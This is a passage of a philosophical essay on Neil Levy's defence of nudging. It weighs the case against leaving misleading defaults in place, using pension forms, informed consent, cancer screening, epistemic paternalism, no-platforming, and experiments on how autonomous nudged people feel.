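The flattering portrait of John that the court printed with every report made it harder for Leo to accept good evidence, even though nobody meant it to influence him. An official who refused on principle to change how the court presented the trial would have left Leo with that difficulty. Levy thinks many critics of nudging make the same mistake, because they worry about how nudges affect people's autonomy and overlook what happens to it when nobody nudges.

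### Levy's reversal

Levy's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People read some recommendation into almost any setting in which they choose.
2. If nobody has improved the setting, the recommendation is often a bad one.
3. People who follow a bad recommendation act on bad reasons, which makes them less able to govern themselves.
4. Someone who could correct the setting but refuses leaves people with those bad reasons.
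5. So refusing to nudge can harm people's autonomy.

In *Bad Beliefs*, Levy states the conclusion more strongly. He writes that opponents of nudges are unknowingly "advocating the deception of others", and that nudging well is simply offering honest testimony. He doesn't think every setting needs to change, and says there is nothing to argue about when the existing default is good.

The first premise has some experimental support, since people draw conclusions about a policy maker's views even when there is no default. But the argument doesn't cover people who keep a default out of inertia, since the form hasn't given them a bad reason. Changing the default might still save them from a poor retirement, but that is an argument about their welfare rather than their autonomy. Levy's case against bad defaults, like his defense of good ones, depends on defaults working as advice.

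"Deception" is also too strong a word for what most critics want. Someone can object to employers steering their staff without wanting the staff to believe that 3 per cent is enough, and may be happy for the employer to tell them that it isn't.

### Three employers

Suppose three firms have inherited the same pension form, with a 3 per cent contribution printed in the box, and all three know this is too little for most of their staff.

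- Ashby leaves the form alone and says nothing.
- Birch prints 8 per cent instead.
- Cole empties the box, so that everyone has to write in a figure, and prints a note beside it. The note says that most people on this pay need to save about 8 per cent, but that anyone with an expensive loan may do better to pay it off first.

Levy's argument counts against Ashby and in favour of Birch. It doesn't seem to count against Cole. Although Cole has refused to set a default, its staff are not relying on bad advice, so the fourth premise isn't true of it.

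Levy could reply that Cole is nudging too, since it chose to require a figure and decided what to put in the note and where to print it. But if Cole's form is a nudge, hardly any critics of nudges would object to it. The argument then shows that employers should correct bad advice, but not that they should use a default to do so when a sentence would be enough.

On Levy's account, Cole's form should be better than Birch's. Both recommend 8 per cent, but Cole's note also explains why the figure may not suit Tom. Birch's form has the advantage that more staff would probably save, because automatic enrolment has produced higher enrolment than a required choice. Some of the extra savers may take a default as stronger advice than a note. The rest would have decided against saving after reading Cole's note, so something other than advice is keeping them in Birch's scheme. The more such savers there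 are, the less Birch can defend its form as honest testimony.

Cole's form also has drawbacks. A tired new employee might write down any number just to finish the form, and some people would much rather leave the decision to somebody competent. Cole could add a box marked "choose a rate for me" and explain that ticking it means 8 per cent. Anyone who ticked the box would have decided to delegate, which Ruth did not do when she signed a form with a figure already on it.

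Most people seem to prefer Cole's approach when they are in the designer's position. In two experiments, *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) asked impartial participants how far they wanted to interfere with somebody else's choice. They interfered far less when the chooser was well informed, and treated a lack of knowledge as a reason to step in. Most preferred giving the chooser information to overriding her, even when they could have hidden their influence by keeping her ignorant. A small minority did withhold information strategically. These results suggest that people think they should try to inform someone before using her ignorance as an excuse to take over.

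### Whether failing to correct is as bad as misleading

Ashby could say that it has done nothing to Ruth, and that leaving people alone is normally a way of respecting them. *Moving from ‘fully’ to ‘appropriately’ informed consent in genomics* describes a common view that respecting autonomy means not interfering. For doctors, this rules out coercing or deceiving patients. According to the article, however, these prohibitions don't fully justify the rules on informed consent. A doctor who never mentions a treatment's risks may not have coerced or deceived anyone. To explain why she should have mentioned them, we have to say that she also owed the patient some help in making the decision.

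It still seems to matter why the bad figure is on the form. Suppose that Ashby matches its employees' contributions and chose 3 per cent to keep its own costs down. Ruth's reasons are no worse than if Ashby had inherited the figure, but Ashby has now exploited her rather than just neglected an old form. *Choosing how to decide*, which is about end-of-life care, makes a similar distinction. If a patient agrees to surgery largely because the doctor happened to mention it first, the doctor may still act on that consent. That might not be true if the doctor mentioned surgery first to sway her.

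However, neglect can come close to deception. A newspaper that discovers a mistake in a story and leaves it online does more than fail to help its readers. Ashby is in much the same position. It prints the form, its staff reasonably assume that it vouches for the figure, and it knows the figure is poor. A stranger who noticed the problem would have a much weaker duty to say anything. Levy's accusation therefore applies fairly well to Ashby, but not to a philosopher who merely argues that Birch shouldn't steer its staff.

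### Four kinds of withholding

People use the word "withholding" for several acts that affect autonomy in different ways:

| Act | Example | What it does to Ruth's autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a misleading setting in place | Ashby keeps 3 per cent on the form | Damages her rational agency by giving her a bad reason |
| Not telling her a relevant fact | Ashby doesn't say how little 3 per cent will buy | Damages her rational agency, and her volitional autonomy if she then saves too little for her own aims |
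| Keeping misleading claims from her | Ashby blocks the fund manager's comparison site on office computers | May improve her reasoning, but narrows her freedom to choose her sources and may let Ashby dominate her |
| Giving her information in a form she can't use | Ashby sends her a 90-page guide to pension law | Leaves her options open but does little for her rational agency |

Levy's argument is about misleading settings, but it extends easily to Ashby's silence and to the 90-page guide, since in each case Ruth lacks good reasons that Ashby could have given her. Its implications for blocking the website are much less clear. Blocking it might leave Ruth with better reasons, but only because Ashby has decided which reasons she will see.

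### Informed consent

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of Nadine Montgomery, a woman with diabetes whose obstetrician had not told her of a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The obstetrician believed that most women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean, and that this was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was left with severe disabilities. The court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think significant, or that the doctor should realise matters to that particular patient.

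The obstetrician's silence damaged Montgomery's rational agency because it deprived her of a fact that bore directly on her decision. It also restricted her freedom of choice in practice, since she had no reason to ask for a caesarean. The obstetrician may have been right about the medical risks of caesareans, but Montgomery was entitled to decide how to weigh those risks against the risk to her son.

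The court allowed doctors to withhold information if they reasonably believe that disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health. They may not do so just because they think she will choose badly. If a patient is so distressed that bad news would leave her unable to decide, she might be more autonomous if the doctor waited to tell her. But a doctor who could withhold whatever might change the patient's mind would be controlling her decision, even with kind intentions.

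Patients can also say that they don't want to know. A woman who wants to spend her last months without discussing survival rates may be acting on values she has held all her life. If she makes that choice herself, she is exercising her volitional autonomy, and a doctor who insisted on telling her everything would be overriding it. Her choice still seems to be a problem for anyone who thinks autonomy requires good reasons, since it leaves her with fewer of them. *Choosing how to decide* proposes letting patients choose how they and their doctors will make decisions, once they have been told what the possible arrangements involve. The patient then needs to understand what she is giving up, even if she never learns the details.

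Telling patients more doesn't always help them decide. *Challenging the Comparison in Montgomery Between Patients and ‘Consumers Exercising Choices’* points out that real patients are often anxious and dependent on their doctors, unlike the calm decision-makers in bioethics textbooks. Disclosure is an "alluringly simple" answer to the difficulty of unfamiliar decisions. The Supreme Court also warned that doctors don't fulfil their duty by bombarding patients with technical information.

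Levy (2012) went further in *Forced to be free?*, arguing that biases make it harder for patients to use informed consent to pursue their most important goals, and that constraining the consent procedure is the best way to promote their autonomy. For example, a hospital might require a patient considering refusing an amputation to meet people who have had one, because healthy people tend to misjudge what living with a disability would be like. This would limit her freedom to decide however she likes, but it would give her more evidence and leave the decision to her.

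Such a constraint is easier to defend than keeping her ignorant, but the argument for it has to change if Levy's later views are right. In *Bad Beliefs*, he says he used to attribute bad beliefs to irrationality but now thinks people mostly respond rationally to poor evidence. If patients do too, hospitals have less reason to protect them from their own thinking and should concentrate on giving them better evidence. The meeting with amputees is still defensible, because it gives the patient evidence. A compulsory waiting period meant only to let a bias wear off would need a separate defence.

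### Decisions about very premature babies

The parents of an extremely premature baby may have to decide within hours whether doctors should try to keep the baby alive. *Neonatology in Austria* (Stanak, 2020) describes a national guideline that recommends comfort care for babies born in the 22nd week of pregnancy and active treatment from the 24th. For babies born in the 23rd week, doctors and parents decide together.

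In this setting, doctors can hardly avoid influencing parents. When researchers asked volunteers to imagine a baby born in the 23rd week, and randomly presented either resuscitation or comfort care as the default, they tended to follow the default. The volunteers were also more likely to choose resuscitation if they read about rates of survival without disability than if they read about death and disability. Every hospital has its own view of when treatment is worthwhile, and doctors find it difficult to talk to parents without revealing it.

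Some of the evidence reflects earlier treatment decisions. If a hospital restricts treatment for babies born at 24 weeks, few of them will survive, and the low survival rate will seem to justify the restriction. Parents who hear the rate may not realize that it is partly a result of the hospital's policy. A doctor who reports it accurately without explaining this leaves the misleading context uncorrected.

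Stanak applies Levy's idea of epistemic pollution to parents who find exaggerated accounts of disability online, or survival stories that give false hope. Stanak calls such pollution an obstacle to a voluntary decision but not a form of coercion, which seems right. Under Aristotle's definition of "voluntary", which Stanak uses, either ignorance or compulsion can make an act involuntary. Nobody is forcing these parents, but if they refuse treatment because of a false story, they don't know what they are refusing.

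Stanak is less convincing about nudges, and counts as coercive every nudge that doesn't make people more responsive to evidence. Since doctors have to describe the baby's chances somehow, this definition could make ordinary conversation coercive. Doctors can often reduce the influence of framing by mentioning both survival and death, such as by saying that out of 100 such babies 60 live and 40 die. They can also present numbers in ways that are easier to compare. If one procedure kills 120 patients out of 1,000 and another kills 24 out of 100, many people choose the second, even though it is twice as dangerous. They may prefer the first once they see both as percentages. Stanak recommends visual decision aids for this purpose, but warns that their designers can introduce their own biases.

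Stanak also thinks that learning about nudges changes a doctor's responsibilities. A doctor who has never heard of framing effects has an excuse for causing them, but one who knows about them is responsible for the result whether she uses them deliberately or ignores them. This supports Levy against the view that doing nothing is always innocent. It doesn't follow that the doctor should steer the parents towards a particular decision. Nobody knows for certain what is best for a baby born in the 23rd week, and part of the disagreement is about what kind of life is worth having, which the parents are at least as well placed to judge as the doctor.

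### Keeping evidence from people to improve their beliefs

Courts regularly withhold information to help people reach the truth. A judge may keep a defendant's past crimes from a jury, for example, because jurors tend to make too much of them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (1991) called this epistemic paternalism. *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* (Pritchard, 2013) quotes his explanation that such rules protect jurors from "their own 'folly'", much as parents keep dangerous toys from children.

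The example shows that withholding evidence can be justified, but juries are unusual. As Pritchard notes, the rules of evidence mainly benefit the defendant. Jurors have no right to convict an innocent person to exercise their own judgement, whereas Ruth has a right to make mistakes with her own pension. The rules are also public, and lawyers for both sides can argue about them before a judge, but Ashby's staff might never find out that Ashby had blocked a website.

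Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defends epistemic paternalism more broadly in a book of that name (2013). He argues that people are too confident in their own judgement to correct their biases voluntarily, so others may sometimes have to impose the correction. He sets two conditions. The interference must be highly likely to improve the beliefs of everyone it affects, and the epistemic reasons for it must not conflict with other reasons, such as moral ones. Under the second condition, a strong enough claim of autonomy can still rule out a proposal that would make people's beliefs more accurate.

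Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, asks why improving someone's beliefs should justify interfering with her. One answer is that better beliefs make her life go better, but then epistemic paternalism is ordinary paternalism and faces the same objections. The other is that accurate beliefs are valuable in themselves, but it is hard to see why this value should outweigh her wish to conduct her own inquiries, especially if she doesn't care about the subject. Ashby can easily give the first answer, since Ruth's beliefs about pensions affect how comfortably she will live. But Ashby cannot then claim that blocking the website is less intrusive than other paternalism because it concerns only her beliefs.

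Paternalists also have to decide which improvements to count. Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij measure success by true beliefs. Pritchard argues that even if only truth matters from a purely epistemic point of view, knowledge may be more valuable than mere true belief in other ways, for instance by being more useful. A paternalist would then have reason to aim for knowledge.

Fratantonio's *Can Epistemic Paternalistic Practice Make Us Better Epistemic Agents?* gives two examples in which withholding information improves a person's beliefs without improving how they form them. Peter is so afraid of spiders that he always believes there are none around, even when he can see their webs. His friend Jane secretly removes the webs and the spiders. Peter's belief is now true and fits his evidence, but he still holds it out of fear. Jenny believes whatever she reads, including stories about unicorns, so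 her parents let her read only history books. She may now gain real knowledge of history, because the books are reliable and she couldn't easily have picked up a bad one. But she is still as gullible as before, and would believe a fantasy novel if she found one at a friend's house.

Fratantonio concludes that withholding evidence can give people true beliefs and perhaps knowledge, but probably won't improve their habits of thought. She is more hopeful about nudges. The philosopher Daniella Meehan argued that nudges only hide bad habits, as bubble wrap protects a vase without making it less fragile, and that they make people intellectually lazy. Fratantonio replies that whether a nudge's effects last is an empirical question. She also asks how nudges could create a lasting habit of laziness if they cannot change people's habits.

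Another objection is that hiding evidence can distort beliefs the paternalist wasn't thinking about. Suppose a health agency wants people to believe, correctly, that a vaccine is safe for almost everyone. It leaves out a report that people on a particular blood pressure drug sometimes faint after the injection, because it expects readers to panic. One reader takes that drug and has fainted twice since her injection. She believes that the vaccine is safe for almost everyone, but she wrongly concludes that she has a heart problem. The agency knew more about the vaccine than she did, but it didn't know that she took the drug or had fainted.

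If people usually draw sensible conclusions from accurate evidence, hiding some of it will more often cause mistakes on other subjects than prevent them. The danger is smaller when the evidence bears on only one question, as it often does in a trial. In a large and varied public, somebody will nearly always have a use for the missing fact, which makes Ahlstrom-Vij's first condition very hard to meet.

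### Ending false balance

Levy wants news organisations to stop giving two sides equal time when nearly all experts agree. He thinks this would improve people's evidence, because equal time makes the experts seem evenly divided.

That suggestion can be strong. Suppose a viewer thinks that either 97 per cent or 50 per cent of experts accept a claim, and that the two are equally likely. She then watches a programme with two expert guests, one for the claim and one against. Two experts picked at random would disagree 50 per cent of the time if experts were evenly divided, but only about 6 per cent of the time (2 × 0.97 × 0.03) if 97 per cent accepted the claim. If she assumes the guests were picked at random, she should become about 90 per cent confident that experts are evenly divided.

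If an audience member knew that a programme's producers always invite one guest from each side, she could not infer from the programme how experts are divided. The producers could therefore remove the misleading evidence without silencing anyone, either by explaining how they choose guests or by stating that nearly all experts accept the claim. When National Public Radio reported on acid rain in 1990, it could have given its listeners more information by describing Edward Krug's argument and adding that other scientists had refuted it years before.

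Giving dissenters less airtime also differs from what Jane did to Peter's house. Journalists must always leave things out, and a fair summary of what experts think doesn't stop anyone from reading more. The proposal becomes epistemic paternalism only if broadcasters hide that dissenters exist or make their arguments hard to find.

### Refusing speakers a platform

In *Why no-platforming is sometimes a justifiable position*, Levy (2019) makes the more controversial proposal that universities should sometimes refuse to let people speak. He accepts that argument produces knowledge and that suppressing speech has drawbacks. But he says an invitation is itself evidence for the speaker's views, because universities choose whom to invite. Opponents who answer the speaker's arguments still can't argue away the evidence that the invitation provides.

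Suppose a department invites one in 20 of the possible speakers whose views are sound, and one in 100 of those whose views are not. An invitation then multiplies the odds that a speaker's views are sound by five. Someone who was 10 per cent confident that a speaker's views were sound should become about 36 per cent confident on hearing of the invitation. Levy is right that a brilliant rebuttal at the event may not reach everyone who heard about the invitation. But the department can weaken the evidence the invitation provides considerably by explaining, for instance, that it invited the speaker so that students could practise answering a bad argument.

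Peters and Nottelmann (2021), in *Weighing the costs*, reply that refusing a platform produces misleading evidence too. If a university turns away everyone who holds a certain view, however well they argue, outsiders learn less from the agreement among those who remain. Outsiders may suspect that the agreement is politically motivated, and so trust the university less about vaccines or the climate.

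The same article argues that students lose something when they never meet a sincere opponent. In an experiment by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, groups discussed how much compensation an injured person should get, and one member argued from a script for a high sum. When the others thought she meant it, they came up with more thoughts on both sides than when they knew she was playing devil's advocate. The experiment had only 47 participants, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the common experience that people argue harder for what they believe.

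Hosts may also misjudge which views are false. Peters and Nottelmann cite a study by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which people good at mathematics made more mistakes when the right answer contradicted their politics. University staff often have strong political feelings about the most controversial speakers, so they have reason to distrust their own certainty.

These objections do not apply to Levy's main examples. Peters and Nottelmann set aside speakers who break the law, talk nonsense or try to manipulate their audience, and they include typical Holocaust deniers and climate change deniers in these groups. They also allow that moral reasons may justify refusing other speakers a platform. They object that nobody has weighed the epistemic costs of refusal against the benefits in the remaining cases. Levy has moved somewhat closer to their position by also defending the more modest claim that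 misleading evidence is a powerful consideration that other considerations may outweigh. *Not up for debate* (2026) likewise treats the epistemic reasons on both sides as ones that stronger reasons can override.

### Whether Levy is consistent

Levy objects to withholding good reasons but is willing to withhold bad ones. His best defence is that in both cases he applies the rule that nobody should knowingly give others misleading recommendations. An invitation from a university is the university's recommendation, just as the figure on the pension form is Ashby's. When the university declines to invite a climate change denier, it withholds an endorsement he doesn't deserve, but his books and videos remain available to anyone who wants them.

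A critic can answer that a talk contains arguments as well as an endorsement, and that refusing the speaker a platform removes both. When Cole gives Ruth advice, she can judge it for herself, and question or ignore it. A student can't question an argument she has never heard, and she may not know that she has missed one. Withholding an argument from her therefore requires somebody else to have already judged it correctly.

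The critic's answer is stronger the more the refusal deprives people of arguments they wouldn't otherwise meet, while Levy's is stronger when the platform is mostly an honour, as with a graduation speech, which people don't attend to hear both sides. A university can often let someone present his arguments without giving him the honour. It could refuse him a prestigious lecture but let him take part in a seminar with an expert on the subject, which Peters and Nottelmann think has fewer risks.

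Ashby could similarly leave the comparison site open and tell its staff that a fund manager pays for the "independent" badge. Ruth would then have the site's advice and a good reason to doubt it. But the warning would help her only if she had reason to trust Ashby more than she trusts the site.

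## Who designs the choices, and whether people can check them

Designers also have to decide whom to trust. Suppose a fourth firm, Dunn, wants its staff to retire comfortably and asks its payroll manager to pick a good default. He finds a recommendation of 14 per cent on the comparison site with the "independent" badge and prints that on the form. The fund manager behind the site earns a fee on every pound that Dunn's staff save. The staff are now following the fund manager's advice, and they have less reason to suspect it than if they had found the site themselves, because it reaches them through an employer who means well.

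Designers have no special protection from this on Levy's account. In *Response to commentators*, he says that even experts depend on what others tell them in their own fields, and may be unable to tell whether they are improving a reliable practice or adding to an unreliable one. He also admits that *Bad Beliefs* neglected the question of who should design nudges. This is a large omission because a default can pass on bad advice as easily as good. A default is no evidence at all once hostile designers are as common as honest ones and can't be told apart from them.

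### Good reasoning that serves someone else

Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, agrees with Levy that people can reason well when nudged, but thinks designers can exploit this.

Parmer explains nudges in terms of heuristics, which are simple rules for deciding from a few considerations. One such rule is to leave things as they are if you don't know enough to make an informed choice. On this account, a feature of the setting is a nudge if it enables someone to use a rule she is already disposed to use. The figure on the pension form does this for Ruth. It begins to work when she judges that she doesn't know enough about pensions, and it succeeds when she signs.

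She can still change her mind after making the judgement and before signing, and Parmer thinks that reasoning well depends on this. The rule has to be a good one for the situation, and she has to be able to set it aside when she sees a reason to. She might have a stronger reason to choose another figure, as Tom would if he remembered his loan. Or she might learn that her employer picked the figure to save itself money, and then its being on the form would no longer be a reason to choose it. According to Parmer, a responsible designer therefore uses nudges that rely on good rules, draw on people's own view of their reasons, and stop influencing people who see a reason to do something else. Parmer knew of no direct test of whether nudges do stop influencing people in such cases. The later experiment by Forsgren and colleagues is encouraging, since players relied less on a default that had served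 them badly.

A grocer could meet all three requirements and still take advantage of his customers. In Parmer's example, he puts snacks with high profit margins by the entrance and better snacks, at much the same price, by the tills. Many customers take the first snack that is good enough, which is a sensible way to shop. Suppose that, by her own standards, one customer rates the shop's four snacks 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of 10, and accepts anything rated 6 or above. If she came across them in random order, she would get a 7.5 on average. A grocer who wanted to please her would put the 9 first, but this one puts the 6 first. How well she does by following her rule therefore depends on the order the grocer chooses.

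Parmer rejects the objection that the customer isn't acting on motives that are truly her own. Parmer argues that the trick works best on people whose motives are their own, since a customer who is perfectly happy to take the first decent snack has no wish to stop herself. Parmer concludes that the grocer leaves her ability to guide herself intact and uses it to undermine her autonomy in some other respect, but does not settle which. Non-domination seems the best candidate, because the grocer largely controls what she ends up with and she has no say in how he arranges the shop.

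Levy could call the display a misleading recommendation, like a salesman's bad advice. But that description doesn't fit a customer who knows that shops put profitable goods at the front and takes the first decent snack anyway to save time, because nobody has deceived her. The damage is limited, since the grocer can't get her to take anything she would score below 6. With pensions, though, the gap between good enough and best can be very large. If Ruth regards anything from 5 to 12 per cent as good enough, an employer who matches her contributions could save a lot of money by printing 5.

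### Facts and values

Even a designer with nothing to gain may misjudge what people want. Birch probably knows more than Ruth about fees and investment returns. It knows less about whether she would rather retire early or spend more on her children now, and it may have no way to find out about debts like Tom's. The 8 per cent on its form rests on a forecast of what that much saving will buy and a judgement that this is worth going without the money today. Ruth has good reason to defer to Birch on the forecast, but much less on the judgement.

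Facts and values are harder to separate in medicine. Bioethicists often defend medical nudges by saying they help patients choose in line with their own values, for example when a clinic books a screening appointment that a patient would otherwise forget to make. Zameska (2024), in *Why we should not "help bad choosers"*, quotes one supporter of this argument, Levy, who wrote that nudging could spare patients some "choices that they can be expected to regret". Zameska objects that other people's values are already built into the screening.

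The main example is prostate cancer screening, which starts with a blood test for a protein called PSA. If the level is above a threshold, doctors take tissue samples from the prostate (a biopsy). No threshold neatly separates men with cancer from men without it. In one large trial, doctors took samples from men whose PSA had always been below 4 nanograms per millilitre and found cancer in 15 per cent of them. Many prostate cancers never cause harm, so finding more of them is not always a benefit.

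Choosing a threshold takes more than medical knowledge, because people who agree on all the figures can still disagree about which threshold is better. Suppose, using invented figures, that testing 1,000 men with a threshold of 4 leads to 80 biopsies and finds 20 dangerous cancers, while a threshold of 3 leads to 130 biopsies and finds 24. The lower threshold finds four more dangerous cancers but also leads to 46 more biopsies that find none, or between 11 and 12 for each extra cancer. Someone who would accept 20 needless biopsies to find one dangerous cancer will prefer the lower threshold, while someone who would accept only five will prefer the higher one.

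Zameska draws on Biddle's *Epistemic risks in cancer screening* (2020), which identified similar judgements later in the process. Doctors decide how many samples to take, and a pathologist then gives the samples a Gleason score, which grades how aggressive the cancer looks. In unclear cases, a pathologist who leans towards high scores will send some men for treatment they don't need, and one who leans towards low scores will miss some who need it. Zameska adds that experts also make value judgements before screening, when they decide what to count as a disease. The HSE's *Ethical Issues in Population Cancer Screening Programmes*, an evidence review for Ireland's health service, notes that values are integral to planning public health measures, although much of the literature leaves them implicit.

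*Cancer Screening and Inductive Risk* (Plutynski, 2017) sets out a general argument for this from philosophers of science. When people will act on a hypothesis, the decision to accept it should depend partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. Some philosophers reply that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can just report how probable each one is. For screening, that would mean telling a man his chance of having a dangerous cancer and letting him decide about the biopsy. A clinic that books appointments automatically can't stay neutral in this way, because it has to decide for whom the benefits are likely to outweigh the harms.

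Zameska infers that a nudge towards screening may lead a man to decide by someone else's attitude to risk. The man can refuse screening, but he won't know whose judgement was behind the nudge or what it was. Officials could instead defend the nudge by its average benefit to the population, but they would be giving up the claim that it serves each patient's own values.

Zameska accepts that how much this matters depends on whether doctors can explain the judgements to patients. A threshold seems fairly easy to explain, perhaps with figures like those above, but one pathologist's habits with borderline samples are much harder to convey. The objection also applies without a nudge, since a man who books his own appointment faces the same threshold and pathologist. A reminder or an automatic booking may still bring many men closer to what they want than forgetting would. Zameska argues only that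 defenders of screening can't assume a nudge towards it is neutral between patients' values, and doesn't oppose screening itself.

### People who haven't made up their minds

A man considering a biopsy may have a settled attitude to risk that his doctor could ask about. Raskoff (2022), in *Nudges and hard choices*, considers people who have not yet decided what matters most to them. A student is torn between becoming a doctor and becoming a philosopher. She prefers medicine in some respects and philosophy in others, but neither overall. A 1 per cent rise in doctors' pay doesn't settle the matter, as it would if she were indifferent. Raskoff thinks the student has to decide how much weight to give to money, freedom and helping people, and that in doing so she partly decides what kind of person to be. Raskoff calls this formative autonomy.

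Now suppose the student's academic adviser has already registered her for the medical courses and tells her she is free to cancel if she wants to give up a career in medicine. She may drift into medicine because that is the easiest path, and miss an opportunity to form her own preferences. Or she may come to prefer medicine because she has got used to it. Raskoff thinks the second outcome is arguably worse, because the adviser has settled her preferences for her.

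Defenders of nudges often say that nudges do little harm because they mainly affect people who have no strong preference. They can cite a study by Halpern and colleagues in which seriously ill patients wrote instructions for their future care. The patients tended to choose the form's default, whether it favored comfort or longer life, and none changed their choices after learning about the experiment. Gorin and colleagues took this as support for nudging patients who lack settled preferences. Raskoff draws the opposite conclusion, because these are the patients who most need to work out what they want. Their sticking with their choices is weak evidence that the default suited them, since the default may have shaped what they wanted.

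Hard choices also limit how far Levy's account can justify a default. The student can infer the adviser's opinion from the default he sets, and he may know things about medical careers that she doesn't. But if neither career is better for her until she has settled her priorities, there is no right answer yet for him to recommend.

Raskoff does not object to nudges towards a healthy breakfast or a cheaper version of the same drug, and she accepts that other benefits can outweigh a loss of formative autonomy. She would welcome nudges that get people to stop and think, or that prompt doctors to start difficult conversations. A decision about pension contributions matters less than decisions about a career or the end of life, but more than the choice of breakfast. Cole's empty box and note suit Ruth better than Birch's printed figure to the extent that she has not yet decided how to balance the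 present against the future.

### Whether nudged people feel less autonomous

In *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021) ran three online experiments on how nudges make people feel. They asked people taking a five-minute survey whether they would spend another five minutes on a longer version for no extra pay. For some participants, the longer version was already selected. Participants then rated statements such as "I feel that my choice is definitely an expression of myself" on a scale from 1 to 5.

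In the first experiment, 451 people only imagined the choice. Those who imagined a default expected to feel slightly less autonomous than those who imagined none (3.80 against 3.96), but the difference could have been due to chance. In the second, 454 people chose for real. More people took the longer survey when it was the default (61 per cent against 45 per cent), but the groups with and without the default felt about equally autonomous.

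The third experiment, with 1,322 people, included both imagined and real choices. This time some participants were also told that the researchers had preselected an option to make people more likely to choose it.

| | No default | Default, unexplained | Default, explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected autonomy in the imagined choice | 3.90 | 3.78 | 3.69 |
| Chose the longer survey in the real choice | 43% | 50% | 49% |

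When people imagined the choice, only the explained default clearly lowered the autonomy they expected to feel. Feelings of autonomy didn't detectably differ among people who made the choice for real, whether or not they had read the explanation.

Neither default clearly worked in the real choice, since increases of this size could easily have been due to chance. Unlike those in the second experiment, participants had to wait at least ten seconds before answering, which may have made them think. Among participants who correctly remembered how the question had appeared, the unexplained default worked and the explained one didn't, but people who remember such details may differ from the rest in other ways. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether announcing a nudge weakens it. Wachner and colleagues cite several other studies in which announced nudges worked as well as unannounced ones,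 which agrees with Kroese's results from the food display.

These findings count against the claim that nudges leave people feeling pushed around, at least when only five minutes are at stake. That matters because people who feel in control of their lives tend to be healthier and happier. But feeling autonomous is poor evidence of rational agency. People can't resent an influence they don't know about, so the grocer's customers would probably rate their choices highly as expressions of themselves, as would Ruth after following the advice of a site with a fake badge.

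The answers of people who had read the explanation are more informative, and they give some support to Christman's test, which asks whether a person would feel alienated from her choice if she knew what had caused it. But the explained default changed few choices, so these participants had little to feel alienated from. The explanation also described how the default worked but gave no reason to distrust the people who set it. Ashby's staff would probably mind hearing that Ashby chose 3 per cent to save money, even if they might not mind hearing that people tend to stick with defaults. These ratings also can't show whether Ashby dominates the staff, because people can feel free under a manager whom nobody can overrule.

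### The effects of constant nudging

Bovens feared that living among nudges for years could make people less responsible. Riley (2017), in *The Beneficent Nudge Program and Epistemic Injustice*, has a similar worry about Sunstein's proposal that regulators should usually respond with nudges when people's mistakes cause markets to fail. Riley accepts that individual nudges can be permissible and respect autonomy, but argues that people learn to reason critically by doing it, and that a society that constantly nudged them would give them too little practice. Riley considers this a form of epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people in their capacity as knowers.

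It is an injustice partly because some people may lose more than others. Suppose senior staff at Birch get an hour with an adviser to go through the options, while the warehouse staff get only the form. Ten years later, the senior staff will probably be better than the warehouse staff at telling a good pension from a bad one.

Meehan (2024), in *Epistemic Vices in a Non-Ideal World*, illustrates the objection that nudges only hide bad intellectual habits and make people lazy with the example of Harry, who gets his political news from unreliable sites and won't look at anything better. His flatmate could nudge him by leaving a more reliable news programme on the television, but Harry would still be closed-minded. Meehan also discusses Michigan, which made parents attend a session about vaccines before they could exempt their children from vaccination rules. Exemptions fell by 39 per cent.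 McKenna, in *Persuasion and Intellectual Autonomy*, points out that the sessions may have changed parents' minds or just been a nuisance, and that a big enough nuisance may not count as a nudge.

McKenna replies to both Riley and Meehan that a nudge can stop someone from using an ability on one occasion without stopping her from developing it, and may even help her develop it. Closed-minded people seldom notice that they are closed-minded, but Harry might gradually become more open-minded if he got into the habit of watching better programmes. This is a good defence of occasional nudges, but Riley was worried about a great many of them, and neither side has evidence about their effects over decades.

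A polluted information environment makes the worry more serious. Staff who have had sensible defaults for 20 years have had no reason to check one, so they will be poorly prepared if a less scrupulous firm takes over. Defaults that are always right also give people no practice in judging whom to trust. They need that practice even if, as Levy could answer, working out a contribution rate on their own was never a very useful skill.

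### Safeguards

Rie Iizuka and Chie Kobayashi argue in a commentary on Levy's *Bad Beliefs* that nudges are compatible with autonomy only if they are transparent, because people will otherwise find them hard to resist and be unable to judge whether the nudges serve their own idea of a good life. Levy replies in *Response to commentators* that nudges raise no special problem here, since they are recommendations like any others. He agrees that it is often good to say what a recommendation is for, but thinks the context usually makes this clear. For example, people understand a pension default as an attempt to find the right balance between income now and income in retirement.

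Ashby's staff would understand it the same way, but they would be wrong if Ashby chose 3 per cent to cut its own costs. They need to know who chose the figure and on what evidence, who gains from it, and whom it doesn't suit. Someone independent must also be able to check the answers, because a firm that sets a self-serving default may lie about it.

Disclosure protects people only if they act on what they learn. Gadsby suggested testing this with defaults that people know to be random. Levy predicts that people will be discerning about such defaults when the choice matters to them. If they kept following defaults they knew to be random, that would undermine both his account of defaults and the case for disclosure as a safeguard.

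Being able to opt out easily didn't help Tom, because he didn't think of his loan. A question about debts next to the box would have helped him more than another reminder that he was free to choose. Opting out is also less useful to Raskoff's student, who has no settled preference to act on, and to a patient who wants screening but would have chosen a different threshold.

Iizuka and Kobayashi also want the public to help control how officials use nudges, and here Levy largely agrees. He accepts that people may reasonably suspect that a nudge serves some groups but not their own, and he calls for more consultation and a wider range of designers. He also concedes that his book should have discussed epistemic injustice, because people whom institutions have ignored or exploited have good reason to distrust those institutions.

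Public involvement is most useful for questions of value. A panel of patients could discuss how many needless biopsies are worth doing to find one dangerous cancer, and a staff committee would probably include somebody with an expensive loan. A committee that can overrule the employer also reduces domination, which disclosure alone does not. But its members will read the same polluted websites as everyone else, and the figure they agree on still won't suit everybody. If the employer can ignore the committee, the committee may only make the employer's choice look more legitimate.

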